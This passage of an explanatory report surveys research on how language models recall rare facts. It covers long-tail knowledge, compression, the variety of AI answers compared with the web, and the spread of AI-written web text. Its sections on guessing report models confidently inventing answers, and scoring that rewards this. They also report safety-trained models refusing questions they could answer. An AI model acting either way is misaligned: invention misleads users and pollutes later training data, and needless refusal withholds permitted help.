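A fact that appears a thousand times therefore gets up to a thousand times as much push as one that appears once. The push weakens only as the model learns the fact and *P* approaches 1.

Training on other text keeps changing the weights that store a rare fact before the model sees that fact again. Badhe and colleagues explain that models represent more features than they can keep separate, and that rare features overlap most with others, so common patterns easily overwrite them. Rare names also tend to split into more tokens. If a model gets each of five tokens right 80 per cent of the time, it produces the whole name only 33 per cent of the time.

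### Counting the documents behind an answer

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, measured how recall depends on repetition. They ran a program over 2.1 terabytes of training text to identify the people, places and things in each document. For the question of where Dante was born, for example, they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. The counts are rough, because when they checked 300 such documents by hand, 33 per cent contained enough information to answer the question and another 27 per cent contained something relevant.

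BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25 per cent of trivia questions correctly when its training data contained about ten relevant documents, and more than 55 per cent when it contained about 10,000. Each tenfold increase in relevant documents added about ten percentage points on average.

People who had the relevant text in front of them did best on the questions with the fewest relevant training documents, which suggests that questions about rare facts are not simply harder. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a model with 4.8 billion weights twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a selected set of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents but barely changed on the rarest ones, because the first model could seldom answer those either.

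For questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, accuracy rose steadily with each tenfold increase in model size. If that trend continued, a model would need more than 10¹⁸ weights to match human accuracy, over five million times as many as BLOOM, though the paper's introduction gives 10¹⁵ instead. Collecting more web text also seemed unpromising, because facts that were rare in one of five large collections were usually rare in the others.

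### What larger models have gained

Recent tests don't directly check that estimate because they use different questions, but models with far fewer than 10¹⁸ weights now recall many obscure facts. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) describes one informal test about Hackergame, an annual hacking contest at a Chinese university. In May 2024, GPT-4o recalled that the contest existed but invented names for its challenges. Nine months later, Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed nineteen real challenges from the 2023 contest.

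Li also tested 201 models on questions at seven levels of obscurity. Among 93 open models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion weights, accuracy rose steadily with each tenfold increase in size. Newer models did no better than older ones of the same size, although ever smaller models have gained reasoning skills. Li's explanation is that a model has to store a founding year because it cannot work one out from general knowledge. Specifying one year between 1500 and 2025 takes about 9 bits of information, and earlier research suggests that a model can store 2 to 4 bits per weight.

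If model collapse were under way, with AI-written text on the web displacing rare facts in training data, newer models of a given size should get fewer of those facts right. Li estimated a change of +0.13 percentage points a month, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.04 to +0.33. The interval allows a fall of at most about half a point a year, though better training methods could have hidden a larger loss.

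Li removed questions that a weaker reference model answered correctly and a stronger one missed, which probably makes the relation between size and knowledge look more consistent than it is. Even one of the largest models, with 1.6 trillion weights, could not reliably name the field and one piece of work of a computer scientist whose papers had 10 to 50 citations. Storage capacity may not be the main obstacle. Li cites an estimate that a model with a trillion weights could memorise every fact in Wikidata, a large public database, but only by training on the data a hundred times.

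The best closed models have improved quickly. The testing company Artificial Analysis uses *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a set of difficult questions drawn from academic and industry sources on 42 topics. On the original version, the company at one point listed GPT-5.5 as the most accurate model, with 57 per cent, and later listed Claude Fable 5.1 with 67 per cent. In October 2026 it removed questions that had become too easy. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the harder set, lists Claude Fable 5.2 with 79 per cent. However, the questions cover economically important subjects, on which many people publish.

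### What reasoning and retrieval add

Many current models can reason, meaning they generate intermediate text before answering. This helps most with facts that a model has stored but can't readily produce. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They gave each model the article's text up to the fact and counted the fact as stored if the model could supply the missing part. They counted it as recalled only if the model also answered four questions without the article, two of which asked for the fact in reverse. For example, a model had to know both where Oasis played its first concert and which famous band first played at the Boardwalk club.

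Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5 per cent of the facts from the least-read fifth of pages and 99.5 per cent of those from the most-read fifth. Without reasoning, it recalled 63 per cent of the rare facts it had stored and 85 per cent of the popular ones. Reasoning raised these figures to 83 and 96 per cent, narrowing the gap between rare and popular facts by about two fifths. By reasoning, models built for it recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly, and at most about 20 per cent of those they had not stored.

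Calderon and colleagues conclude that leading models now struggle mainly to recall facts they have stored, rather than to store them. That may be true of facts in Wikipedia, which developers often include several times in training data. But a scientist with twenty citations rarely has a Wikipedia page, and Li's results suggest that models never stored many facts of this kind.

A model can also know one account of a fact and omit another. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models on 1,094 questions on which web sources disagree, written using pages that a standard quality filter rejects. Kimi K3, the best of the models, gave both accounts for 52 per cent of the questions and only one for 45 per cent. Reasoning raised GPT-5.6 Sol's share of answers with both accounts by 14 percentage points but slightly lowered the share for two very small models. For 19 per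 cent of the questions, even the best answer from the 32 models omitted one account.

Models gave both accounts more often when more pages supported the less common one. Extra pages for the more common account were mainly associated with answers that gave only that account. Some omissions are harmless. In one test example, one website gives Mother Teresa's date of birth as 26 August 1910 and another gives 27 August. She was baptised on the 27th, so a model that gives only the 26th is leaving out an incorrect date. Omitting the less common account would do more harm in a dispute over who first settled a valley.

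Retrieval can close most of the gap in accuracy between rare and common facts if the search finds the right page. When Kandpal and colleagues gave older models the Wikipedia paragraph that contained the answer, the models did better on rare facts than on common ones. When the models instead got three paragraphs chosen by the keyword ranker BM25, they no longer did worse on rare facts, although BM25 found the right paragraph slightly less often for those facts. Those answers were all on Wikipedia, whereas a search for the notebook's transcript would have to find it among everything on the web.

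### Not knowing and guessing

A plain accuracy score gives no credit for admitting ignorance and takes nothing off for inventing an answer. Artificial Analysis (2025) argues that this encourages developers to build models that attempt every question. If a model's best guess has a probability *q* of being right, guessing earns *q* points on average and declining earns none. The company's own net score subtracts a point for each wrong answer, so a guess earns

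*q* − (1 − *q*) = 2*q* − 1

which is positive only if the guess is more likely right than wrong.

Artificial Analysis also reports how often a model guesses when it can't answer correctly, a figure it calls the hallucination rate:

guessing rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

In October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) put this rate at 50 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5, 11 per cent for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put it at 59 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra.

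For four models, the published scores also imply how many of every hundred questions each got right and wrong. The numbers are rounded.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | 12 | 9 | about 57% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4% |

Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest guessing rate in the table but gives fewer wrong answers than Claude Opus 5.5, because it knows more of the facts and so has fewer questions to guess on. That advantage disappears on subjects that no model knows well. If each model knew only ten of a hundred facts about a district's building crafts and guessed at the same rate as before, Claude Fable 5.2 would give about 51 wrong answers and Gemini 4 Argon about four.

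Li reports that models with strict safety training can refuse questions they could otherwise answer, which can lower their scores by tens of percentage points. Badhe and colleagues describe how training on human ratings can teach a model to hedge on obscure questions by penalizing wrong answers. A builder might be better served by an answer marked as a guess, with a suggestion of where to check it.

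A confidently invented answer is probably worse for rare knowledge than an admission that the model doesn't know. If the model's answer makes clear that it has no recipe for the limestone brick, the builder still has a reason to write to the archive. An invented recipe removes that reason. It can also enter training data if the builder and a few others post it online. Ten copies of it would then influence a later model about ten times as much as one copy of the true recipe.

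Asking a second model may not expose the error. Li found that closely related models often give the same wrong answer about a rare fact, so one can appear to confirm the other. The damage from invented answers depends on how often people check them, which none of these tests measured.

### Losing facts after training

After the main training, developers usually fine-tune a model on conversations and human ratings. Li cites research in which recall of simple facts declined over successive stages of fine-tuning. There is less evidence comparing rare items with common ones. Le found a larger loss for rare words than for common ones, but in recursive training rather than ordinary fine-tuning. It is hard to tell whether fine-tuning erases rare facts from the leading models or only makes the models less likely to state them. Researchers could find out by running the completion test of Calderon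 and colleagues before and after fine-tuning.

Developers and users also compress models to run them more cheaply. *Quantisation* stores each weight with fewer bits, and *pruning* deletes weights or whole layers. Quantisation usually does little damage to a model's recall of well-known facts. *UniComp* (2026) reports that quantised models kept more than 97 per cent of their scores on common knowledge tests. Pruned models also kept much of their factual knowledge but became much worse at multilingual tasks, which is a concern for people who use small languages. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Through a Compressed Lens*, also found that quantisation mostly caused modest losses of factual recall, and that smaller models lost more.

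Rare facts do not always suffer most. Wu, Semenova and colleagues (2026), in *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, applied 11 methods to three models with eight or nine billion weights and calculated, for common and rare facts separately,

retention = accuracy after compression / accuracy before compression

Mild compression preserved similar shares of common and rare facts. Harsher compression tended to remove a larger share of the common facts, though this varied between models and methods.

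Accuracy on common facts started about 30 percentage points higher than on rare ones and stayed higher in every model that still worked after compression, so rare facts were not safer. If accuracy fell from 50 to 25 per cent on common facts and from 20 to 12 per cent on rare ones, the model would keep a larger share of its accuracy on rare facts but still get most of them wrong. Some correct answers about obscure people may also be easy guesses, such as a nationality that the name suggests, which a model could still get right after losing the real knowledge.

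*ACE-Compression* (2026) found the opposite. Detailed knowledge about particular roles declined more than broad academic knowledge, slightly under quantisation and more steeply under pruning. However, it compared scores on two separate tests, which may differ in more than the rarity of their facts. Wu and colleagues sorted questions within the same tests by popularity, which isolates rarity better, although they tried only fairly small models.

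The study also found that compressed models often remained confident when they gave wrong answers to questions they had answered correctly before compression. A person using the cheaper, compressed version may therefore see no sign that the model has lost a fact.

Data filtering can remove a fact before a model learns it. When Kandpal and colleagues deleted every relevant document, the measured loss was largest for common facts because the model had known few of the rare ones to begin with. In Pan and colleagues' tests, the three strongest models gave at least one correct account for more than 97 per cent of the questions drawn from rejected pages. But the tests included only facts that authoritative sources such as Wikipedia also supported, so the models could have learned them elsewhere. The brick recipe is on only one page, so a model could not learn it elsewhere if that page failed the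 filter.

### Facts that never reach a test

Each of these tests needs an answer key, so it can cover only facts that someone has already written down and checked. Using AI to write the questions narrows the range further. Li had GPT-5 write questions at set levels of obscurity, but about 82 per cent ended up in the two easiest levels whatever the instructions. Most of the harder questions had to come from Wikidata and from records of scientific publications. The tests cannot cover a craft that its practitioners never wrote down. They could include the limestone brick only after someone had found and read the notebook, which would already make the recipe less likely to be lost.

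A wrong answer also does not mean that a fact is lost, since its source may survive. A model that was not trained on the recipe but could search the archive's transcripts would be more useful to the builder than a larger model whose training data included the recipe once.

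## How varied AI answers are compared with a web search

Researchers can collect many AI answers on one subject and count the different claims in them to find out how much of the subject people would encounter if many of them asked AI systems about it. A test with an answer key shows only whether a model can give a particular fact. In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) counted the claims made by 27 models on 155 topics, many of them tied to one of 12 countries, to measure *epistemic diversity*, the variety of claims about the world in a set of answers.

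### From answers to a count of claims

In the 2026 version of the study, each model received 200 requests per topic, such as "write me an essay about democracy". It answered each request once from what it had learned in training and once with passages retrieved from the web. This produced 1.7 million answers, which a language model split into 70 million short claims.

A smaller model then grouped the claims by meaning, putting two claims together if each implied the other. "Claude Shannon is the father of information theory" and its negation therefore went into different groups. Another model graded samples of the groups 4.17 out of 5 for coherence. About 14 per cent of the ungrouped claims it checked should have been in a group, which makes the answers look somewhat more varied than they are.

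The researchers scored each set of claims by its *Hill-Shannon diversity*, a measure that ecologists use to compare the variety of species in different places. If *p* is the share of claims in each group, then

*D* = exp(−Σ *p* ln *p*)

*D* is the effective number of equally common claims. If 100 claims about lime kilns fall into four groups of 25, *D* is 4. If one group has 85 claims and the other three have 5 each, *D* is only 1.8, because a reader would mostly see the same claim.

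Larger samples catch more rare claims, so a fair comparison has to account for how complete each sample is, known as its coverage. Coverage is roughly 1 minus the share of claims that occur only once. If 300 of 1,000 claims occur once, coverage is about 70 per cent, and the next claim has about a 30 per cent chance of being new. Wright and colleagues shrank the more complete samples until their coverage matched that of the least complete one.

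The score gives little weight to rare claims. Suppose 1,000 equally common claims make up 99.9 per cent of what a model states about a subject, and 100 equally rare claims make up the rest. *D* is then about 1,006. If the model stopped making all 100 rare claims, *D* would fall only to 1,000. A model could lose rare claims and still score higher if its common claims became more evenly spread at the same time.

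### More varied than older models, less varied than the web

Every model gave less varied answers than the top 40 Google results for each topic, which the researchers measured by the same method. GPT-5, the best model, averaged 2,621, while the web search averaged at least 3,110, or 19 per cent more. The true gap is probably larger, because the search samples were usually too incomplete to be matched with the models' samples. Between late 2022 and 2025, newer versions of the Llama, Gemma and OpenAI models generally gave more varied answers than older ones, while the Qwen models did not. GPT-5 scored more than five times as high as GPT-4o.

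The average variety score was about 940 without retrieval, and retrieval added about 660. Larger models gave less varied answers. Models with up to eight billion weights scored about 220 points above medium-sized ones, and the largest scored about 190 below them.

Wright and colleagues suspect that larger models give less varied answers because they memorise more and therefore repeat themselves. Errors could also explain part of the difference, because the score counts false claims as well as true ones. A model that invented a different founding year each time would score higher than one that always gave the right year. Small models may make more of these errors, since Li's tests found that they know fewer obscure facts.

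Retrieval added the most variety to answers about general topics and topics from the United States, India, Russia, France and China. It tended to add more variety for countries whose topics returned more varied pages in searches run from the United States (correlation 0.73).

To see whose accounts the models draw on, the researchers compared answers the models gave from their training alone with Wikipedia articles in English and in local languages. For five of eight countries, the answers reflected a significantly wider range of claims from the English articles than from the local ones, and the reverse was not true for any country. All the requests were in English, so people who ask in other languages may get a different mix of claims.

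The study provides little evidence about very rare subjects. Every topic needed an English Wikipedia article rated at least "C", a grade for articles with substantial content, so the limestone brick would not have qualified. The topics include Napoleon and K-pop, and even the more obscure ones, such as a 1999 shooting at a South African military base, are well documented. A model that mentions more aspects of Napoleon's life may not have become better at recalling something recorded in only one notebook.

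The results are also ageing, since the newest model in the study was GPT-5, from August 2025. The study included no Claude or Gemini models. Wright and colleagues present the rise in variety as evidence against predictions of knowledge collapse. It counts against the idea that models' answers keep getting less varied, but Peterson's prediction also concerns what people think is worth seeking, which no test of models alone can measure.

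### Similar texts and different ideas

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, reached a bleaker verdict with a different measure. They took 100 open-ended requests based on what real users had typed, and collected 50 answers to each from every model. They converted each answer into a list of numbers, as neural rankers do with documents, and calculated the cosine similarity of each pair:

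similarity = ⟨*a*, *b*⟩ / (|*a*| |*b*|)

Cosine similarity compares two answers after each has been converted into a list of numbers. It is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction and close to 0 if they are unrelated. In 79 per cent of cases, answers from the same model had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models gave identical answers when asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth.

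Two answers to the same request always have a good deal in common, so a similarity of 0.8 does not by itself show that they express the same idea. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) measured the similarity of answers that express different ideas, such as one that compares time to a river and another that compares it to a thief. The median was 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20 and 32 per cent of such pairs exceeded 0.8. In one of the tests by Jiang and colleagues, 61 per cent of all pairs exceeded 0.8. Some convergence therefore remains, but much less than the raw numbers suggest.

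The choice of measure also explains why Wright and colleagues found progress. When they applied cosine similarity to their own answers, most of the improvement over time disappeared, and so did the benefit of retrieval. The sentence about Claude Shannon and its negation have a similarity of 0.94. Two essays on democracy will resemble each other even if each contains ten facts that the other lacks. Cosine similarity mostly measures that resemblance, so it largely misses the differences in facts that a count of claims picks up.

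The measured variety of AI answers depends on which answers researchers include. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models to "Write a metaphor about time", 50 times each, and identified what each answer compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5 per cent of the answers. They calculated an effective number of 6.2 comparisons, using the Hill-Shannon diversity formula. But 132 answers offered several metaphors each, and 26 of the 37 different comparisons appeared only in those answers. Among answers that gave only one metaphor, the effective number was 1.9.

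Neither study of metaphors shows whether people would give more varied answers. Writers have compared time to a river since antiquity, and volunteers might do so as often as AI does. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers but suspected that AI had written most of them.

Yang, Wenger and So (2026), in *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, compared AI responses with human ones on three tasks: thinking of unusual uses for everyday objects, listing unrelated words, and writing Harry Potter fan fiction. For each task, they took the responses of one group of people and calculated what share had a close match among the responses of a second, equally large group, and what share had a close match among the same number of AI responses.

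The second group of people matched about 89 per cent of the responses on every task. The models averaged 35 per cent on unusual uses, 39 per cent on unrelated words and 47 per cent on fan fiction. Sampling more randomly raised these figures to between 50 and 55 per cent, but produced more responses unlike anything people had written. Combining the output of several models brought smaller gains with each model added.

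The gap was widest for the most unusual human responses. In fan fiction, the passages that one model missed more often included fragmentary prose and characters from outside the Harry Potter books. The study used small open models with at most 32 billion weights, and its tasks call for imagination more than knowledge. Still, these results show more directly than an average similarity score that AI answers tend to leave out unusual material.

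### What later training removes

A *base model* has had only its main training. Developers then fine-tune it on example answers, and often on judgments by people or another AI of which answer is better, which is called *preference training*. Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, tested whether preference training narrows a model's concepts. They compared five pairs of models with seven billion weights each. Only one model in each pair had gone through preference training.

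Researchers asked language models which colour goes with each of 199 words, and simulated 150 different people by varying the prompts or the randomness. Real people disagree with each other more than they disagree with themselves when asked twice. The researchers scored this difference at 15.8 for people, and no model came close. Models with preference training mostly scored the same as or lower than their counterparts without it, although in one pair based on Google's Gemma, the model with preference training sometimes scored higher.

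Preference training may not be the main cause, however. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) followed Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published a copy after each stage of training. It measured how much each copy's repeated answers differed from each other on 15 tasks. The table gives the average change at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's variety.

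| Version of Olmo 3 | Example answers | Preferences | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Chat | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Reinforcement learning here means rewarding the model mainly for answers that a program can check. The reasoning version lost most of its variety at the first stage, when it trained on examples written by just two other AI models. The chat version started from the narrowed reasoning model but trained on examples from a wider range of sources. It regained some variety, then lost more during preference training. This suggests that narrow synthetic data is a cause, though the two versions also differed in other ways.

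Some of the lost variety was just wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct answers on one programming test, 38 per cent of the drop in variety remained, so most of the drop came from fewer mistakes. On a test of following instructions, 83 per cent remained. Questions about contested values have no list of correct answers to check against, and the reasoning version lost 78 per cent of its variety on those. These figures are based on cosine similarity, so they can't be converted into a number of lost views.

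In *Narrowing the Horizon*, Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026) asked base models and their finished versions from eight open families for solutions to climate change, using 64 differently worded requests and collecting 50 answers to each. They sorted the solutions into 48 topics. The finished models mentioned renewable energy far more often than the base models did, and socio-political change and alternative economic systems less often.

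The odds of mentioning renewable energy were about 45 times as high for the large finished models as for the smaller base models. Peter and colleagues describe this as 45 times more likely, but odds exaggerate the change in probability. If a base model mentioned renewables in 10 per cent of its answers, a 45-fold increase in odds would raise that to 83 per cent, about eight times as many answers.

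The requests typically asked for one sentence giving the best or most promising concrete solution. A model that follows instructions well might leave out social change simply because it is harder to describe as one concrete step. After training, the open models mentioned nuclear energy less often, but it was common in answers from four newer commercial and open models, including GPT-5-Nano and Claude Haiku. Economic alternatives remained rare in the newer models' answers. ClimateGPT, a model trained specifically on climate, stayed closer to the base models' range of answers.

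The pattern also appeared in a second test, on poverty and homelessness. Finished models favoured universal basic income and retraining, and mentioned pensions and reform of landlords' practices less often. A reader could easily miss this narrowing, because each answer is sensible and nothing in it shows which other solutions the model might have offered. The comparison with base models doesn't show whether the finished models are narrower than people who write about poverty.

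### One reader and one answer

Wright and colleagues counted claims across 200 requests, but most people ask a question only once. Few people read 40 search results, either. *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI* (Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that people rarely look beyond the first ten results, and often not beyond the first three. For one person, the practical comparison is therefore between one AI answer and a few web pages.

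AI search compares fairly well with ordinary web search in the variety of its answers. For queries that were trending in September 2025, Kirsten and colleagues found that a version of GPT-4o that always searched the web covered 72 per cent of the relevant concepts on average, compared with 67 per cent for Google's ordinary results and 51 per cent for a version that decided whether to search. More than half of the websites behind Google's AI Overviews were not among the top ten ordinary results, so an AI answer can draw on pages that a typical searcher would not open.

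Training that makes a model's answers more alike can also make each answer more complete. In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 on disputed questions. The chat model's answers resembled each other more, but they were over ten times as long and more often presented both sides. Material that appeared in a base answer but not in the chat answer was usually unhelpful. One chat answer often covered the useful content of several base answers.

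*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) calls these two kinds of variety *Overton pluralism* and *distributional pluralism*. A model has Overton pluralism if a single answer includes the whole range of reasonable views, and distributional pluralism if its answers, taken together, match the spread of views in a population. Llama 2 lost some distributional pluralism and gained some Overton pluralism. However, *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) notes that longer answers are harder to read and that adding one group's view can make another group like the answer less.

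Variety across answers still matters, because a society can know things that most of its members don't. Suppose one AI system gives everybody the same 50 claims about a subject, and another gives each person 20 claims chosen at random from 1,000. A single reader learns more from the first system. But among a thousand readers, the first system spreads only 50 claims, while the second spreads all 1,000, each to about 20 people.

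A few readers may be enough to keep rare knowledge from being lost. If one answer in fifty mentions that builders in Tamil Nadu once made a limestone brick, a builder who asks once will almost certainly not hear of it. But if a thousand builders ask, about twenty will, and one of them may be curious enough to write to the archive. A longer, more balanced answer that always omits the brick would serve most of the thousand better, but it would give none of them a reason to write to the archive about it.

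## What has been observed on the web since AI came into wide use

Since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, many programmers have asked AI systems for help in private instead of posting their questions on public forums, where the answers stay for others to find. Researchers have studied this change most closely on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions.

### Questions people no longer ask in public

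*Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (Del Rio-Chanona et al., 2023) compared activity on Stack Overflow with activity on its Russian and Chinese counterparts, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and on mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was less capable. Activity on Stack Overflow fell by about 25 per cent relative to these sites within six months of ChatGPT's release, according to the version published in 2024. A general loss of interest in forums should have affected the other sites too, so this is good evidence that ChatGPT caused much of the early fall. Users voted new posts about as highly as older ones, which suggests that the missing posts were not just duplicates and poor questions.

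The fall has since become much larger. *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2.3 million questions about 30 programming languages. By November 2025, the number of new questions was about 80 per cent below the level predicted from the trend in the two years before ChatGPT. This figure is weaker evidence about causes, because the study has no comparison sites and extends a two-year trend over three more years. The figure would also include any decline from programmers leaving for other reasons, such as a better rival forum.

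Han and colleagues also come closest to measuring changes in how often people ask about rare topics. They sorted Python topics by how many questions each had attracted before ChatGPT's release. After the release, the share of questions about the most common fifth of topics fell, and the share about the rarest fifth rose. They also had a language model grade the difficulty of 54,600 Python questions. Basic questions fell from 33 to 7 per cent of the total, while advanced ones rose from 15 to 54 per cent.

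A larger share of a much smaller total can still be a loss. If Python questions fell to a fifth of the expected number, as questions did across all 30 languages, the number of advanced questions changed by a factor of

0.2 × 54/15 = 0.72

That is a fall of 28 per cent, compared with 96 per cent for basic questions. A rare topic would have needed five times its old share to get as many questions as before. The number of questions fell for all 30 languages, though generally less steeply for the less popular ones.

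The rare topics that gained ground were not necessarily old and obscure. Han and colleagues counted the tag for OpenAI's programming interface as rare, and its share of questions rose almost nineteenfold because the technology was new and suddenly popular. A count of earlier questions can't distinguish a new technology that is about to become popular from an old machine that only a few retired engineers can still program.

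Losing easy questions probably destroys little knowledge directly. Hundreds of people may have already asked how to write a loop in Python, and the old answers are still on the site. The harm could come later, if beginners who don't start by posting easy questions never go on to answer hard ones. Han and colleagues worry that these entry points are vanishing, but they counted only questions, so they can't tell from their data whether rare questions still get answers.

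Wikipedia has changed less. *Exploring the Impact of ChatGPT on Wikipedia Engagement* (2024) compared language editions before and after ChatGPT's release, including some in the languages of countries where ChatGPT was unavailable. Most editions had no significant change in their number of editors. Three of the five that did were from the group without ChatGPT, which makes ChatGPT an unlikely explanation.

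*Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT* (Lyu et al., 2025) compared articles that resembled ChatGPT's output with articles that did not. Among articles up to six months old, views and edits barely changed for the similar ones and rose for the dissimilar ones. The study chose popular articles, so this rise is not evidence that articles on obscure subjects also gained. Edit counts also don't distinguish articles that an editor wrote from pasted machine translations, a particular problem in small languages.

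### How much of the web AI has written

Estimates of AI-written text depend on detectors, which come in two main types. Some are classifiers trained on labelled examples of human and AI writing. Others measure how predictable a text is to a language model. Both make mistakes, and a raw count of flagged pages includes those mistakes. If a detector catches a share *s* of AI pages and wrongly flags a share *f* of human ones, then

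AI share = (flagged share − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, measured how often Open Pangram, a free classifier, wrongly flags human writing and how often it misses AI writing. It wrongly flagged 4.5 per cent of English-only pages from before 2022, when almost nothing on the web was AI-written. It caught 72 per cent of AI texts in one English test collection, but only 36 per cent in a collection covering other languages. If it flagged 20 per cent of English pages, correcting for the English error rates would give an AI share of 23 per cent. With the 36 per cent catch rate and the same rate of false alarms, the corrected share would be 49 per cent.

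Visokay and colleagues applied a more elaborate version of this correction to 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl. They estimate that 24 per cent of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The share had grown by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year since.

The reported margin of error, about one percentage point either way, understates the uncertainty because it assumes that the detector's error rates changed only once after 2021. When a trial version of the model let the false-alarm rate change gradually, the estimate fell anywhere between 9 and 22 per cent. The researchers also ran a second detector, based on predictability, on pages with English text. It flagged only 8 to 13 per cent of the recent pages that Open Pangram flagged, so the result depends mainly on Open Pangram.

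Other estimates differ widely, partly because they count different things. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, sampled English pages of any age. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) used the Internet Archive's first copies of English web pages. Graphite, the search-marketing firm where Druck and Smith work, counts only articles and estimates that as many new ones now come from AI as from people. Its clients have a stake in how AI changes search.

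| Estimate by | Pages counted | Share with AI text |
|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | All ages and languages, August 2026 | 24% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English, all ages, July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English, dated after ChatGPT's release | over a third |
| Dolezal and colleagues | English, newly published, mid-2025 | about 35% |
| Graphite | English articles, newly published | about half |

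Much of the gap between the low and high figures comes from whether they include pages written before ChatGPT was released. The figure for dated pages is less certain than it looks, because Pew Research Center found a publication date on only 10 to 15 per cent of pages, and these may not be typical.

The two figures for pages of all ages differ partly because Visokay and colleagues left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text. They calculate that the same detector would flag roughly 13 to 19 per cent of all English pages. They say this range brackets Pew's 10 per cent, but 10 is below the range, so some of the difference remains unexplained.

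For rare knowledge, who supplied the facts matters more than who wrote the sentences. Open Pangram flagged 94 per cent of a set of texts that people had written with AI. If a retired builder wrote down the brick recipe and asked ChatGPT to correct the grammar, the page would be fresh data, but it would probably count as AI text, just like an invented guide.

AI text is most common on sites that few others link to. Visokay and colleagues ranked sites by PageRank, which gives a site a higher score when well-linked sites link to it. AI text appeared on 11.6 per cent of pages in the most central group, which includes the Internet Archive and the European Union's site. It appeared on 27.5 per cent of pages in the least central group, which contains 90 per cent of all sites, including those of small businesses, local organisations and private individuals. Differences in language, page length and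 type of web address did not explain the gap.

The share of pages therefore overstates how much AI text people read. Over the whole study period, the most central sites held about 4 per cent of the pages, but a reader who followed links at random would spend 30 per cent of their time on them. The share of pages also does not measure how much AI text developers train on, because developers filter web pages, may include Wikipedia several times and can use older collections.

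Still, something like the brick recipe is likely to be found on a small local site. A growing AI share on such sites could mean that machine-written pages have replaced human ones or only been added alongside them. In the second case, nothing is lost from the web, but a search has more pages to get through. The estimates also leave out apps, sites that block crawlers and pages behind logins, where many people now share what they know.

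Dolezal and colleagues also tested whether AI text makes the web less varied. AI pages resembled each other more than human pages did (average cosine similarity 0.070 versus 0.053), and pages overall were more similar in months with more AI text. The researchers found no significant link between the amount of AI text and factual errors or uniformity of style. But if people use AI mostly for marketing, those pages would be more alike even if people had written them. Cosine similarity also misses most differences in facts, as the comparison of AI answers with web searches showed.

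### Which sites AI search cites

In February 2026, 60 per cent of US adults said they read the AI summaries above search results, according to Pew Research Center's *A majority of Americans say they read AI summaries*. Audits differ on whether these summaries lead to lesser-known sites.

Kirsten and colleagues found that AI systems cite less-visited sites somewhat more often than Google's ordinary results do. Of the sites in Google's ordinary results, 11 per cent were not among the million most visited, compared with 15 per cent for Google's AI Overviews and 14 to 19 per cent across all five AI systems. Of the sites cited by AI Overviews, 27 per cent did not appear in the first hundred ordinary results.

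Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines*, also found more variety in AI search. Across almost 56,000 queries, 37 per cent of the sites appeared only in AI results. But they compared six AI systems with two ordinary search engines, and six systems would probably find some sites that two miss even if each system cited the same number of sites.

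For *The Rise of AI Search*, Aral, Li and Zuo (2026) ran the same 12,000 queries in 2024 and 2025 and collected results from 243 countries. AI search linked to the thousand most visited sites significantly more often than ordinary search did, and to less-visited sites significantly less often. Kirsten and colleagues, whose results came from far fewer places, had found instead that AI Overviews cited the top thousand sites slightly less often than ordinary results did, 34 per cent of the time compared with 38.

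The two studies used different queries and locations, and neither explains why their results conflict. The differences in results are probably too small and too dependent on the product to support a general claim either way. In the study by Kirsten and colleagues, AI Overviews typically cited nine pages, while a version of GPT-4o that decided whether to search typically cited none.

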